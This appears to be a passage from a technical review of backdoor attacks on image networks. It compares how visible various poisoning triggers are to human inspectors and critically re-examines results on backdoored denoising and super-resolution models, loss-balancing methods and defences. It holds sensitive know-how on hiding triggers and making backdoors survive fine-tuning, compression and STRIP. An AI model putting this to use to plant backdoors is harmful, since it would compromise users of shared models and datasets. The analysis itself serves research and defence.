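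PSNR depends only on the mean squared error (MSE) between the original and the triggered image, which is easy to estimate for most of the six triggers. In the settings that Jiang and colleagues used on image-to-image networks, the Gaussian noise has σ = 20, so its MSE is σ², or 400. The patch is a 16 × 16 square in the corner of a 128 × 128 image, which is 1/64 of the pixels. If it differs from the original by 128 brightness levels, its MSE is 128²/64 = 256. The blend has a ratio of 10%, so if the two pictures differ by 80 levels (as a root mean square), it changes the original by 8 levels and its MSE is 64.

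The table adds the colour shift of (20, 5, 10) used as an example earlier, and a reflection that adds 10% of a picture with a root-mean-square brightness of 130:

| Trigger | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 400 | 22.1 dB |
| Patch | 256 | 24.0 dB |
| Colour shift | 175 | 25.7 dB |
| Reflection | 169 | 25.9 dB |
| Blend | 64 | 30.1 dB |

These figures ignore clipping, which weakens the noise slightly and so raises its PSNR. A photo filter has no single figure, because the size of the change depends on the colours in the image.

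The patch scores only 2 dB better than the noise, but the two look nothing alike. The patch is an obvious square, while the noise makes a photograph grainy, as if taken in poor light. The colour shift scores only slightly better than the patch, although a viewer who has never seen the original could easily miss it.

A patch's PSNR also rises with image size. In a 512 × 512 image, the same 16 × 16 square has a PSNR of 36.1 dB but is still clearly visible.

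### LPIPS scores for all six

LPIPS, which compares features from a trained network instead of pixels, should come closer to human perception. Jiang and colleagues used it to compare all six triggers, along with the trigger they optimised for image-to-image networks, on four sets of images (a lower value means a closer match to the original):

| Trigger | CSet8 | Set14 | ImageNet | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
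| Patch | 0.0071 | 0.0041 | 0.0040 | 0.0051 |
| Colour shift | 0.0087 | 0.0257 | 0.0229 | 0.0198 |
| Blend | 0.0328 | 0.0107 | 0.0181 | 0.0202 |
| Reflection | 0.0134 | 0.0327 | 0.0427 | 0.0294 |
| Photo filter | 0.0195 | 0.0381 | 0.0458 | 0.0316 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0568 | 0.0506 | 0.0714 | 0.0785 |
| Optimised trigger | 0.0317 | 0.0342 | 0.0413 | 0.0280 |

They conclude that all the triggers are highly stealthy, because every distance is below 0.08. But they did not check that limit against human judgements, and it is four times the 0.02 they had allowed in their search for a colour trigger. Only the patch would meet the stricter limit on all four datasets, while Gaussian noise and the optimised trigger would fail on every one. (The comparison is rough, since LPIPS values depend on which network supplies the features.)

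The patch scores best mainly because LPIPS averages over all positions in the image, whereas people notice the square and ignore the rest. The patch covers 1/64 of the area and leaves the rest unchanged. If the whole difference came from positions under the patch, an average of 0.0040 on ImageNet would mean a distance of about 0.26 there, more than three times the figure for Gaussian noise. This is only an estimate, because the deeper layers of a network also respond to the patch at positions some way outside it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that LPIPS may be less sensitive to local, meaningless changes.

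Gaussian noise, by contrast, alters fine texture everywhere, so every position adds to the distance, but it is hard to notice because people are used to grainy photographs. It should be even harder to notice on a denoiser, where the inputs are already noisy. If an image already has noise of σ = 25, the trigger raises the total only to about 32, and a viewer would see a noisy image in either case.

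### Judging images one at a time

Nguyen and Tran (2021) introduced the geometric warp trigger in *WaNet* and tested whether people could spot it. They picked 25 images of German traffic signs at random, made a triggered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. Forty people then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine. The researchers repeated the test for several kinds of trigger and told participants beforehand how each attack worked and what to look for.

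*BppAttack* (2022) reports a repeat of the test with the same design, also with 40 people. It adds a trigger that reduces the number of brightness levels in each colour channel. The table shows how often participants accepted a triggered image as genuine (a miss) and how often they rejected a clean one (a false alarm):

| Trigger | Misses, *WaNet* | False alarms, *WaNet* | Misses, *BppAttack* | False alarms, *BppAttack* |
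|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Blend | 1.4% | 10.1% | 2.3% | 7.2% |
| Reflection (Refool) | 2.3% | 13.1% | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| Geometric warp | 38.6% | 17.4% | 42.0% | 21.8% |
| Reduced colour depth | – | – | 50.7% | 48.1% |

Guessing would give 50% in every column. The two groups of participants agree well, and both found the three classic triggers easy to spot. By LPIPS, the patch is much harder to see than the other two, but the tests do not show such a wide gap. The patch was the hardest of the three to spot in one test, and reflections were the hardest in the other.

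Reflections caused the most false alarms of the three. Real photographs of traffic signs often contain glare and washed-out colours, and people who have just learned to look for reflections will probably mistake some of these for triggers. This makes Refool somewhat harder to detect, even for trained inspectors, though by much less than its realistic design might suggest.

The test was also easier than most real inspections because half the images had triggers, the participants knew what to expect, and the set also included the clean version of each triggered sign. An untrained person who saw one reflection might accept it as natural, but the test did not measure how often that would happen.

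Interpreting such tests requires the false alarm rate, which is how often people judge clean images to be poisoned. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) describes a study in which 22 people looked at poisoned images from several attacks, and measures stealth by the share that they perceived as poisoned. Without the same figure for clean images, a high share could mean that the trigger is visible or that the participants are suspicious of all images.

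Visibility also depends on the image and on where the trigger is. In *Sneaky Spikes* (2023), 25 participants tried to pick the triggered image out of four. The images came from an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of ordinary pictures. On average, 73.3% of participants noticed a moving trigger, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But they failed to find the trigger when it was in the part of the image with the most activity. A patch on a plain background, which is often found in the corner of a photograph, should therefore be easier to spot than the same patch among leaves.

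*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes how attackers can make a trigger harder to see by poisoning only images that hide it well. The best images depend on the trigger. In one comparison, one image hid a blended trigger well but was a poor choice for a trigger that reduces colour depth, while another image suited the colour-depth trigger but not the blend. Inspection tests on randomly chosen images may therefore overestimate how visible the trigger would be in a careful attacker's training data.

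In a newer test, reported in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, 20 people saw groups of five images and tried to find the poisoned one. They did no better than chance, even after a briefing on typical triggers. The test used only the paper's own trigger, so it provides no evidence on how visible the classic triggers are.

### Comparing with the original

Triggers are easier to spot when an inspector has the original image, because any difference is suspicious, however natural it looks. *Poison Ink* (2021), which introduces a trigger hidden along the edges of objects, tested this kind of comparison. Thirty volunteers, all familiar with backdoor attacks, saw a clean image next to its triggered version and were asked to pick the clean one. They were always right for the patch, the blend and Refool. For the new trigger, they were wrong about half the time,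 which is no better than guessing.

The same images also had scores on the three similarity measures. On ImageNet, the results were:

| Trigger | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 27.03 dB | 0.9921 | 0.0149 | 0% |
| Blend | 19.18 dB | 0.7921 | 0.2097 | 0% |
| Reflection (Refool) | 16.59 dB | 0.7701 | 0.2461 | 0% |
| Poison Ink | 41.62 dB | 0.9915 | 0.0020 | 53.33% |

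The patch has a slightly higher SSIM than Poison Ink, yet it fooled nobody. PSNR and LPIPS rank the two correctly, but both score the patch as far stealthier than the blend, while people found all three classic triggers equally obvious. *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024) has a similar mismatch. On traffic signs, the patch scored better than the paper's own trigger on SSIM and mean squared error, though the paper describes patched images as easy to distinguish from clean ones.

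The 0% error rates in *Poison Ink* are less exact than they look. *Poison Ink* reports 1,500 answers per attack, but every non-zero rate is a multiple of 1/60. If each rate came from only 60 answers, a 0% result would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%, much like the misses in the traffic-sign tests.

The versions of the blend and Refool in this test were also stronger than the ones Jiang and colleagues used on image-to-image networks. A PSNR of 19.18 dB means a root-mean-square change of 28 brightness levels, whereas a 10% blend cannot change any pixel by more than 25.5. The LPIPS distance for the blend on ImageNet is 0.2097 here and 0.0181 in Jiang and colleagues' table, although the two distances were computed with features from different networks. People might be much worse at spotting the fainter blend.

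Side-by-side comparison does not expose every trigger. In *Megatron* (2024), which describes a clean-label attack on vision transformers, volunteers rated how similar each poisoned image was to the original on a scale from 1 to 5. More than half of the poisoned images scored above 4.9. An inspector who has both files can reveal even a change of one brightness level by subtracting one file from the other and magnifying the result, as Nguyen and Tran did to illustrate the attacks. However, a user who downloads a dataset or receives a single image rarely has the original.

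### Colour, filters and noise

None of the three comparisons of classic triggers includes a uniform colour shift, a photo filter or Gaussian noise. To assess how visible their colour trigger is, Jiang and colleagues used the three similarity measures and example images. They describe the shift as imperceptible to a defender who does not know the original, and their triggered images as more natural than those made with Refool, a blend or a filter. These are their own impressions, which no independent participants checked.

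The claim is plausible for someone who sees only the altered image. A red car with a colour shift may look like a car painted a slightly different red, and nothing in the picture shows the original colour. The same applies to a mild filter. Both changes should be much easier to notice next to the original, particularly since the search for a colour shift allowed a PSNR as low as 20 dB.

Of the triggers that people have tested, the reduced colour depth in *BppAttack* is the closest to a uniform shift of 20 levels, and viewers could not tell its images from clean ones. But it changes pixels much less than the shift does. Reducing 256 brightness levels to 32, for example, leaves levels about eight apart, so rounding moves a value by only about four. The paper also uses dithering, which scatters the rounding errors so that smooth areas do not show visible bands. The uniform shift could therefore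 be far more noticeable.

A viewer can notice noise or an unusual tint without suspecting an attack. A useful test of these triggers would measure whether people think an image looks tampered with, as well as whether they think it looks different from the original.

### Scanning a whole dataset

Someone who checks a training set has more evidence than a single image provides, but also far more images to check. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain reflections, and an inspector does as well as Nguyen and Tran's participants. The inspector would catch about 98 of them but also reject about 1,300 clean images, so only about one in 14 rejected images would be poisoned. The inspector would probably do worse in practice, because triggered images would be rare and nobody would have described the trigger in advance.

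A trigger is easier to notice when an inspector sees it in many images. One white square in a corner could be a sticker or a printing fault, but the same square in the same corner of 50 photographs is hard to explain that way. A colour shift that looks natural in one photograph may also stand out on a page of thumbnails if many of them have the same tint.

Averaging can reveal a fixed pattern that is too faint to see in any one image. Suppose a class has 5,000 images, and a fifth of them contain the same Gaussian noise with σ = 20. Averaging the whole class leaves the pattern at a fifth of its strength, or 4 brightness levels. If each pixel varies by 60 levels between photographs, averaging reduces that variation to 60/√5,000, or less than one level. Increasing the contrast would then make the speckle visible. Noise drawn afresh for each image would cancel out, as would most of the detail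 in Refool's varied reflections.

Wrong labels are often easier to notice than the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the 5% poisoning rate of Jiang and colleagues' colour attack means 2,500 images. If they all come from other classes, the target class grows from 5,000 images to 7,500, and a third of them are mislabelled. In the full ImageNet dataset, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, the same rate would add 64,000 mislabelled images to a class of about 1,300. Anyone who opened that folder would notice them immediately, however natural the colours looked. An unrelated target image in super-resolution would be just as easy to notice.

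Clean-label attacks avoid this problem, and Abbasi and colleagues conclude that they make human inspection ineffective. That conclusion is too strong for visible triggers, because an inspector can still see a white square on a correctly labelled image. It is more plausible when the trigger also looks natural or is too faint to see. The attack in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* instead changes a limited share of the labels and none of the training images, so an inspector who looks only for strange images would find nothing.

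## The six triggers tested on denoising and super-resolution

Jiang and colleagues trained backdoored networks for two image-to-image tasks, denoising and super-resolution. They tried the six classifier triggers and a seventh that they optimised for the network under attack. All six classifier triggers made the denoisers output the attacker's picture, but four badly damaged ordinary denoising. In super-resolution, only Gaussian noise produced the attacker's picture reliably on every network.

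### A picture as the target

The backdoored network F has two goals:

F(clean input) = correct picture

F(triggered input) = target image

The target image is the same picture of a bug for every input. Jiang and colleagues chose an unrelated picture, rather than making the network leave noise in the photograph, because it is harder to produce and could do more harm. For a 128 × 128 colour image, the network has to replace 49,152 values.

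Each goal has its own loss, based on pixel differences:

L_main = ‖F(clean input) − correct picture‖

L_backdoor = ‖F(triggered input) − target image‖

The two losses compete because they depend on the same parameters. The network has to restore a clean photograph but discard its triggered copy, even though the two are nearly identical.

The losses also start at very different sizes. If a trained denoiser's output differs from the correct picture by 5 brightness levels (root mean square), and an ordinary photograph differs from the bug by 80, the backdoor loss is 16 times the main loss. Jiang and colleagues argue that if an attacker simply adds the two, the larger one dominates and training can settle on a poor solution.

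### Four ways to balance the losses

The simplest method is static weighting, which multiplies the main loss by 0.9 and the backdoor loss by 0.1 throughout training. The other three adjust these weights during training and come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once.

Uncertainty weighting minimises

L_main / (2σ_m²) + L_backdoor / (2σ_b²) + log(σ_m·σ_b)

The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) explains that training adjusts the two σ values along with the network's parameters, and that a larger σ lowers the weight of its task. For a fixed loss L, the best value is σ² = L, which gives that task a weight of 1/(2L). If the main loss is 0.01 and the backdoor loss is 0.04, the weights are 50 and 12.5, and both tasks contribute equally to the total. The weights can be very uneven. *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses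 for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017) trained a network on three tasks for street scenes, and the weights ended up at about 23 : 0.22 : 1.

Dynamic weight averaging looks at how fast each loss is falling and gives more weight to the slower task. It divides each task's latest loss by the one before, calls the result r, and sets

weight = 2·exp(r/T) / (sum of exp(r/T) over both tasks)

where T controls how strongly the weights respond. If the main loss has stopped falling (r = 1), the backdoor loss has just halved (r = 0.5) and T is 1, the weights are 1.24 and 0.76. The method ignores the sizes of the losses, so a large backdoor loss can still dominate.

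PCGrad ("project conflicting gradients"), introduced by Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, changes the gradients instead of the weights. A loss's gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the other way. Two gradients conflict if they point more than 90° apart. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict is most harmful when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, because a step then helps the dominant task less than expected and hurts the other task more.

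Jiang and colleagues use a one-sided version. When the gradients conflict, they replace the backdoor gradient g_b with

g_b − (g_b·g_m / ‖g_m‖²)·g_m

where g_m is the main gradient. In a network with two parameters, let g_m = (1, 0) and g_b = (−2, 3). Their sum is (−1, 3), and a step against it raises the main loss. The formula changes g_b to (0, 3), the sum becomes (1, 3), and a small step now lowers both losses. Yu and colleagues change both gradients, whereas this version leaves the main one alone and so favours the network's ordinary job.

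### Networks, data and trigger settings

The five networks have quite different designs. MPRNet restores an image in several stages, MIRNet works at several scales at once, and SCUNet combines convolutions with transformer blocks. DPIR is a "plug-and-play" restoration method, and ESRGAN is a super-resolution network known for its perceptual loss. Jiang and colleagues trained every network for both tasks, so ESRGAN also served as a denoiser.

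The datasets are small. The denoisers were trained on the 400 images of Color400 and tested on the eight images of CSet8. The super-resolution models were trained on the 100 images of BSD100 and tested on the 14 images of Set14. With eight test images, a drop of 0.8 in one image's SSIM lowers the average by 0.1. The study is also hard to repeat exactly because it doesn't give the poisoning rate, noise level or enlargement factor.

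Jiang and colleagues used one setting for each trigger:

| Trigger | Setting |
|---|---|
| Patch | 16 × 16 pixels in the top left corner of a 128 × 128 image |
| Blend | The target image, at a ratio of 0.1 |
| Reflection | The target image, at a ratio of 0.1 |
| Colour | One fixed shift, following *Color Backdoor* |
| Filter | One Instagram filter |
| Gaussian noise | Mean 0, standard deviation 20 levels |
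| Optimised | No pixel changed by more than 15 levels |

They do not specify the colour shift or name the filter.

The optimised trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that pushes the output towards the bug whatever the input, so it already has some effect before backdoor training begins. Computing the pattern took between 18 seconds for DPIR and 128 seconds for MIRNet. *Backdoor Attacks against Image-to-Image Networks* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the study's preprint, gives the trigger's limit as 20 levels instead of 15 but reports the same results, so one of the two limits is probably a mistake.

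The two measures of success are both based on SSIM. Clean performance is how closely the output for a clean input matches the correct picture, and target similarity is how closely the output for a triggered input matches the bug.

### Denoising: the bug appears, but clean images suffer

With PCGrad, every trigger produced a close copy of the bug. Among the six classifier triggers, average target similarity ranged from 0.959 for the blend to 0.997 for Gaussian noise, and the lowest result on any network was 0.859, for the colour shift on MPRNet. The optimised trigger averaged 0.999. The triggers differed much more in what they did to clean images:

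| Trigger | DPIR | SCUNet | MPRNet | MIRNet | ESRGAN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.903 |
| Patch | 0.737 | 0.767 | 0.745 | 0.858 | 0.499 | 0.721 |
| Filter | 0.680 | 0.672 | 0.739 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.739 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.591 | 0.751 |
| Colour | 0.795 | 0.751 | 0.743 | 0.836 | 0.789 | 0.783 |
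| Reflection | 0.886 | 0.837 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.877 |
| Blend | 0.883 | 0.876 | 0.885 | 0.894 | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Optimised | 0.894 | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.900 |

The patch lowered clean output quality the most, although it usually has little effect on the clean accuracy of classifiers. On ESRGAN, it cut clean SSIM from 0.911 to 0.499, below the 0.576 of the plainly noisy photograph of Einstein in Wang and Bovik's example. A user who tried this denoiser on a few photographs would probably reject it, so the attack would fail even though the backdoor works.

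The damage is surprising because PCGrad is meant to protect the main task. But it only ensures that a sufficiently small step does not raise the main loss on the current batch of training images. Larger steps can still raise that loss, and even small steps can raise the loss on new images.

The effect of the Gaussian noise trigger varied widely between networks. DPIR and SCUNet lost less than 0.03, while ESRGAN lost 0.32. A backdoored denoiser has to remove ordinary noise but respond to the trigger's noise, and two of the five networks did both.

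Of the six triggers, blend and reflection had the highest average clean performance with all four weightings, including PCGrad. The colour trigger's results depended more on the weighting. On DPIR, its clean SSIM was 0.887 with static weights and 0.795 with PCGrad, and its target similarity was also slightly higher with static weights. A low score in the table may therefore reflect a poor match between the trigger and the training method.

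### Super-resolution: only noise is reliable

In super-resolution, most of the triggers often failed to produce the bug at all. The table shows target similarity with PCGrad, with average clean performance in the last column:

| Trigger | DPIR | SCUNet | MPRNet | MIRNet | ESRGAN | Average | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.859 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.994 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.971 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.807 |
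| Reflection | 0.914 | 0.898 | 0.746 | 0.878 | 0.431 | 0.774 | 0.764 |
| Colour | 0.598 | 0.993 | 0.390 | 0.869 | 0.727 | 0.715 | 0.771 |
| Patch | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.499 | 0.996 | 0.269 | 0.687 | 0.833 |
| Blend | 0.973 | 0.889 | 0.604 | 0.349 | 0.586 | 0.680 | 0.742 |
| Filter | 0.539 | 0.892 | 0.231 | 0.924 | 0.749 | 0.667 | 0.704 |
| Optimised | 0.986 | 0.875 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.968 | 0.854 |

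The averages don't show how much the results differed between models. The patch worked almost perfectly on MIRNet, scoring at least 0.994 with all four weightings, but failed on ESRGAN, where it scored at most 0.36. Because the gap appeared with every weighting, it was not a chance result of one training run. The filter was similarly consistent on MPRNet, scoring below 0.42 every time.

Low scores are hard to interpret because two unrelated pictures usually have an SSIM above zero, and Jiang and colleagues do not report the SSIM between an ordinary enlarged photograph and the bug. The lowest score in the study is 0.160, for the patch on ESRGAN with uncertainty weighting. If an ordinary output also scores about 0.160, the trigger that scored 0.269 had almost no effect.

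The ranking for clean performance also differs greatly from the one for denoising. Of the six triggers, the patch was the most damaging in denoising but the least damaging in super-resolution, while the blend went from least damaging to second most damaging. Some combinations of trigger and model produced a weak attack and still reduced clean performance. On MIRNet, the blend reached a target similarity of only 0.349, yet clean SSIM fell from 0.867 to 0.686.

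Gaussian noise had the highest average target similarity of the six triggers with every weighting. It also left ESRGAN's clean performance intact in super-resolution, at 0.875 against 0.865 for the clean model, although it had ruined that network's clean performance in denoising.

### How much the weighting matters

Averaging the results over the six classifier triggers and five networks shows what each weighting contributes:

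| Weighting | Denoising, clean | Denoising, target | Super-resolution, clean | Super-resolution, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.810 | 0.945 | 0.770 | 0.636 |
| Uncertainty | 0.791 | 0.981 | 0.777 | 0.757 |
| Dynamic averaging | 0.764 | 0.943 | 0.758 | 0.714 |
| PCGrad | 0.792 | 0.976 | 0.770 | 0.750 |

In super-resolution, uncertainty weighting and PCGrad raised target similarity by more than 0.1 without lowering clean performance. In denoising, they raised it much less, and static weighting performed best on clean images. Dynamic averaging performed worst on clean images in both tasks, perhaps because it does not correct for the larger backdoor loss.

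Jiang and colleagues prefer the three adaptive methods mainly because these reduced training loss faster than static weighting on every network. They chose PCGrad for later experiments because the methods differ little in running time. An epoch took between 9 and 93 seconds, so training ESRGAN with PCGrad for the 50 epochs they plot would take about an hour on their single graphics card.

The comparison may be unfair to static weighting, because the main results include only one pair of fixed weights. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that well-chosen fixed weights matched specialised methods on a range of language and vision tasks, and warned that badly tuned baselines had made those methods look better than they were. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025), however, Gama and Grassi found that specialised methods beat equal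 weights on their harder problems, although fixed weights could still be competitive.

Jiang and colleagues varied the backdoor's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 on DPIR. As the weight rose, clean performance fell sharply and target similarity barely improved. But they ran this test only with Gaussian noise and the optimised trigger, which already had target similarities of about 0.95 or higher at a weight of 0.1. The colour and filter triggers had much more room to improve, since they averaged 0.54 and 0.50 in super-resolution under static weighting. A larger fixed weight might have helped them, but nobody has reported testing this.

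### Is the optimised trigger always best?

Jiang and colleagues rank the triggers by the sum of clean performance and target similarity, and conclude that the optimised trigger always has the highest total on every network. This is true if each trigger gets its best weighting on each network, but not at every weighting. The optimised trigger comes first in 34 of the 40 combinations of task, network and weighting (18 in denoising and 16 in super-resolution). In their preprint, Jiang and colleagues say more accurately that it wins in "most cases".

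The six exceptions are:

| Task | Network | Weighting | Winner | Lead over optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | SCUNet | PCGrad | Noise | 0.0003 |
| Denoising | MPRNet | Dynamic averaging | Blend | 0.0268 |
| Super-resolution | DPIR | Dynamic averaging | Noise | 0.0209 |
| Super-resolution | SCUNet | PCGrad | Colour | 0.0025 |
| Super-resolution | MIRNet | Static | Patch | 0.0143 |
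| Super-resolution | MIRNet | Dynamic averaging | Patch | 0.0015 |

The last row corrects an error in the published results. The study gives Gaussian noise a total of 1.8667, but its two parts, 0.8688 and 0.9779, add up to 1.8467. The patch therefore has the highest total, 1.8629.

Some of these leads are too small to be meaningful, as are some of the optimised trigger's leads, one of which is 0.0001. The study reports a single figure for each combination and does not report how much results vary between repeated runs. Some variation is likely, since the backdoored MPRNet denoiser scored 0.915 on clean images, higher than the clean model's 0.908.

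The fixed triggers do much better if the attacker can choose among them. For each network, this table compares the best total from any of the six with the best from the optimised trigger, allowing any of the four weightings:

| Task and network | Best classifier trigger | Its total | Optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, DPIR | Reflection | 1.889 | 1.893 |
| Denoising, SCUNet | Noise | 1.877 | 1.879 |
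| Denoising, MPRNet | Blend | 1.886 | 1.915 |
| Denoising, MIRNet | Reflection | 1.879 | 1.910 |
| Denoising, ESRGAN | Reflection | 1.870 | 1.908 |
| Super-resolution, DPIR | Noise | 1.790 | 1.820 |
| Super-resolution, SCUNet | Colour | 1.717 | 1.736 |
| Super-resolution, MPRNet | Noise | 1.839 | 1.866 |
| Super-resolution, MIRNet | Patch | 1.865 | 1.870 |
| Super-resolution, ESRGAN | Noise | 1.866 | 1.870 |

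The gap between the classifier triggers and the optimised trigger is never more than 0.04. The comparison slightly favours the classifier triggers, because each of their totals is the best of 24 results and the optimised trigger's is the best of four. But a malicious provider could run the same search before publishing a network. The optimised trigger's main advantage is that it works well almost everywhere without a search through other triggers.

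Adding the two scores also hides how an attack fails. With PCGrad, noise on the ESRGAN denoiser and a reflection on the MPRNet super-resolution model both total 1.588. The denoiser reproduces the bug almost perfectly but damages clean photographs (0.591), while the super-resolution model handles clean photographs fairly well (0.842) but produces a poor copy of the bug (0.746). A user would be much more likely to notice the denoiser's damage to clean photographs before the attacker used the trigger.

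Gaussian noise does as well as the optimised trigger on target similarity in super-resolution, although Jiang and colleagues write that only the optimised trigger attacks all the networks well. The lowest similarity score for noise across all networks and weightings is 0.868, against 0.862 for the optimised trigger, and its average is slightly higher. Its clean performance is worse, averaging about 0.81 with PCGrad, compared with 0.85 for the optimised trigger.

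### One strength, and two nearly identical triggers

Jiang and colleagues tested each classifier trigger at a single strength, so a poor result does not show that this kind of trigger cannot work. They tuned the optimised trigger to the network, but they did not search for a better colour shift or a stronger blend. The strengths also differ between triggers. Measured by mean squared error, the noise changes the image roughly six times as much as the blend, which may partly explain why the noise does better in super-resolution.

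The blend and the reflection both use the bug as the overlaid picture, so the triggered input already contains a faint copy of the attacker's target output. The network could produce the bug by amplifying that copy instead of storing the whole picture in its parameters. This may help explain why the two triggers did so little damage in denoising, and a blend with an unrelated cartoon might do worse. It cannot be the full explanation, because the same advantage did not make them reliable in super-resolution.

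Unless the reflection was blurred or doubled, the two triggers are also almost identical, so comparing them tests the reliability of the results. Yet their target similarities on the MIRNet super-resolution model are far apart:

| Weighting | Blend | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.290 | 0.570 |
| Uncertainty | 0.574 | 0.904 |
| Dynamic averaging | 0.783 | 0.427 |
| PCGrad | 0.349 | 0.878 |

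The reflection trigger is far ahead with three weightings and far behind with the fourth. A consistent difference between the triggers would not normally reverse like this, so some of these results probably depend on chance in training. Conclusions that hold across networks and weightings, such as the strength of the noise trigger in super-resolution, are more reliable than any single figure.

All of these results also assume an attacker who controls training. Someone who only supplies poisoned data cannot use PCGrad or choose the weights.

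### Other losses and other targets

Jiang and colleagues repeated the attack after replacing pixel differences in both losses with LPIPS, which compares network features. They report figures only for the optimised trigger with PCGrad, not for the classifier triggers. The triggered outputs were within an LPIPS distance of 0.01 of the bug on every network, and the distance for clean outputs rose by less than 0.005. The optimised attack therefore does not depend on a pixel-based loss. They say that other cases gave the same results.

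An attacker can also choose a target much harder to notice than a bug. In a second attack, Jiang and colleagues trained denoisers to output the correct picture plus a faint perturbation computed to fool a ResNet152 classifier. They then gave the denoised images to three other classifiers, all trained normally. The attack success rate was between 72% and 86%, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. These classifiers already misclassified around 30% of clean images, so ordinary errors may account for part of the success rate. A similar attack worked on object detectors.

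Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist such perturbations, lowered the success rate to between 36% and 46% but also reduced accuracy by about 2.8%. The second attack used the optimised trigger throughout, so its results are not evidence about the six classifier triggers.

### Defence tests

Jiang and colleagues tested four defences, again with the optimised trigger. Two alter the input image before it reaches the network. One of these, bit-depth reduction, lowers the number of brightness levels. The attack remained highly effective as they went from 8 bits per colour (256 levels) to 2 bits (four levels). The other, image compression, degraded ordinary denoising more than it weakened the backdoor when they reduced quality from 100% to 40%.

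In a related experiment, the researchers used a backdoored DPIR network to carry a secret image, which the recipient retrieves with the trigger. The retrieved image had an SSIM of 0.989 with the original when the input was unaltered, 0.981 when the input was reduced to 4 bits, and 0.942 when it was compressed to 40% quality.

The third defence was fine-tuning on clean images, a tenth as many as in the original training set. Over 50 epochs, the denoisers' target similarity never fell below 0.997. Clean performance changed by at most about 0.01, so the fine-tuning may have been too gentle to remove much of the backdoor. The study does not report the learning rate for this test, which matters because Refool survived gentle fine-tuning on classifiers but not a more aggressive version.

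The last defence adapted STRIP, the overlay test for classifiers. Jiang and colleagues overlaid 400 clean images on the input, one at a time, and measured the LPIPS distance between each output and the output for the original input. If a trigger survives the overlay, the network should keep producing the bug, and the distances should be small. On the DPIR denoiser, the only network they tested, clean and triggered images gave almost the same range of distances. They attribute this to the overlay destroying the optimised trigger.

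None of these tests shows how the six classifier triggers would fare. STRIP might detect a patch, because the square stays recognisable under the overlays. Compression could also work better against some of the older triggers, since on CIFAR-10 classifiers it greatly weakened the blend and the patch, though not the colour shift.

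## Further tests on super-resolution and face restoration

In the denoising and super-resolution attacks above, the attacker ran the training and put the trigger in the network's only input. In the attack by Yang and colleagues, the attacker only publishes a poisoned dataset, and the trigger goes into a second image that the network uses as a guide.

### A trigger in the reference image

Ordinary super-resolution must estimate fine detail that the small image no longer contains. A reference-based network can take that detail from a second image, such as a sharp photograph of the same building. It matches parts of the small image to parts of this reference image and transfers the reference texture to the enlarged result.

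Yang and colleagues put the trigger in the reference because users pay little attention to it while looking at the enlarged picture, and it usually differs in brightness from the small image anyway. The reference also has more room for a trigger, since the small image is only 40 × 40 pixels in a fourfold enlargement to 160 × 160.

The training set, CUFED, has 11,871 pairs of photographs of everyday events. In 20% of them, Yang and colleagues added the trigger to the reference, left the small image unchanged, and replaced the correct output with one fixed photograph containing letters, buildings and plants. That photograph appears about 2,370 times as a training target. A simple search for duplicate files would reveal the tampering, though the attack may be hard to notice in use.

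They tested five of the six standard triggers, with WaNet's geometric warp in place of Gaussian noise, on two networks. MASA-SR matches the two images coarsely at first and then in detail, while TTSR uses the attention mechanism of a transformer. The table shows how close the output for a triggered reference came to the target image, as PSNR in decibels:

| Trigger | MASA-SR, CUFED5 | MASA-SR, Manga109 | MASA-SR, Urban100 | TTSR, all three sets |
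|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 30.8 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 11.8–13.2 |
| Warp | 30.0 | 27.2 | 29.7 | 14.3–14.8 |
| Reflection | 28.2 | 21.6 | 25.8 | 15.1–16.3 |
| Blend | 27.8 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 12.3–13.4 |
| Patch | 22.4 | 20.7 | 22.3 | 13.4–14.9 |
| Colour | 9.4 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 13.0–13.7 |

At 30.8 dB, the filter's output differs from the target by about 7 brightness levels (root mean square), so it is a good copy. The patch's middling SSIM of 0.698 on CUFED5 is harder to interpret. A network would average this score if it produced a near-perfect copy for 70% of the images and an ordinary enlargement for the rest. Yang and colleagues' sample outputs for the reflection trigger show this kind of mixture at low poisoning rates.

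### Did most of the triggers succeed?

Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the triggers compromised the model at 20% poisoning, and that attacks generally worked better on MASA-SR than on TTSR. The first conclusion is true only of MASA-SR, since five of the six triggers worked at least partly on that model and none did on TTSR.

A blank picture can score 12 to 16 dB, so a score in this range doesn't show that the output is even a weak copy of the target. For example, if the target's pixels vary by 60 levels around their average, a uniform grey of that average brightness scores 12.6 dB. The low SSIM values confirm the failure. Five triggers never exceeded 0.26 on TTSR, and the best trigger, the reflection, reached only 0.35 to 0.40.

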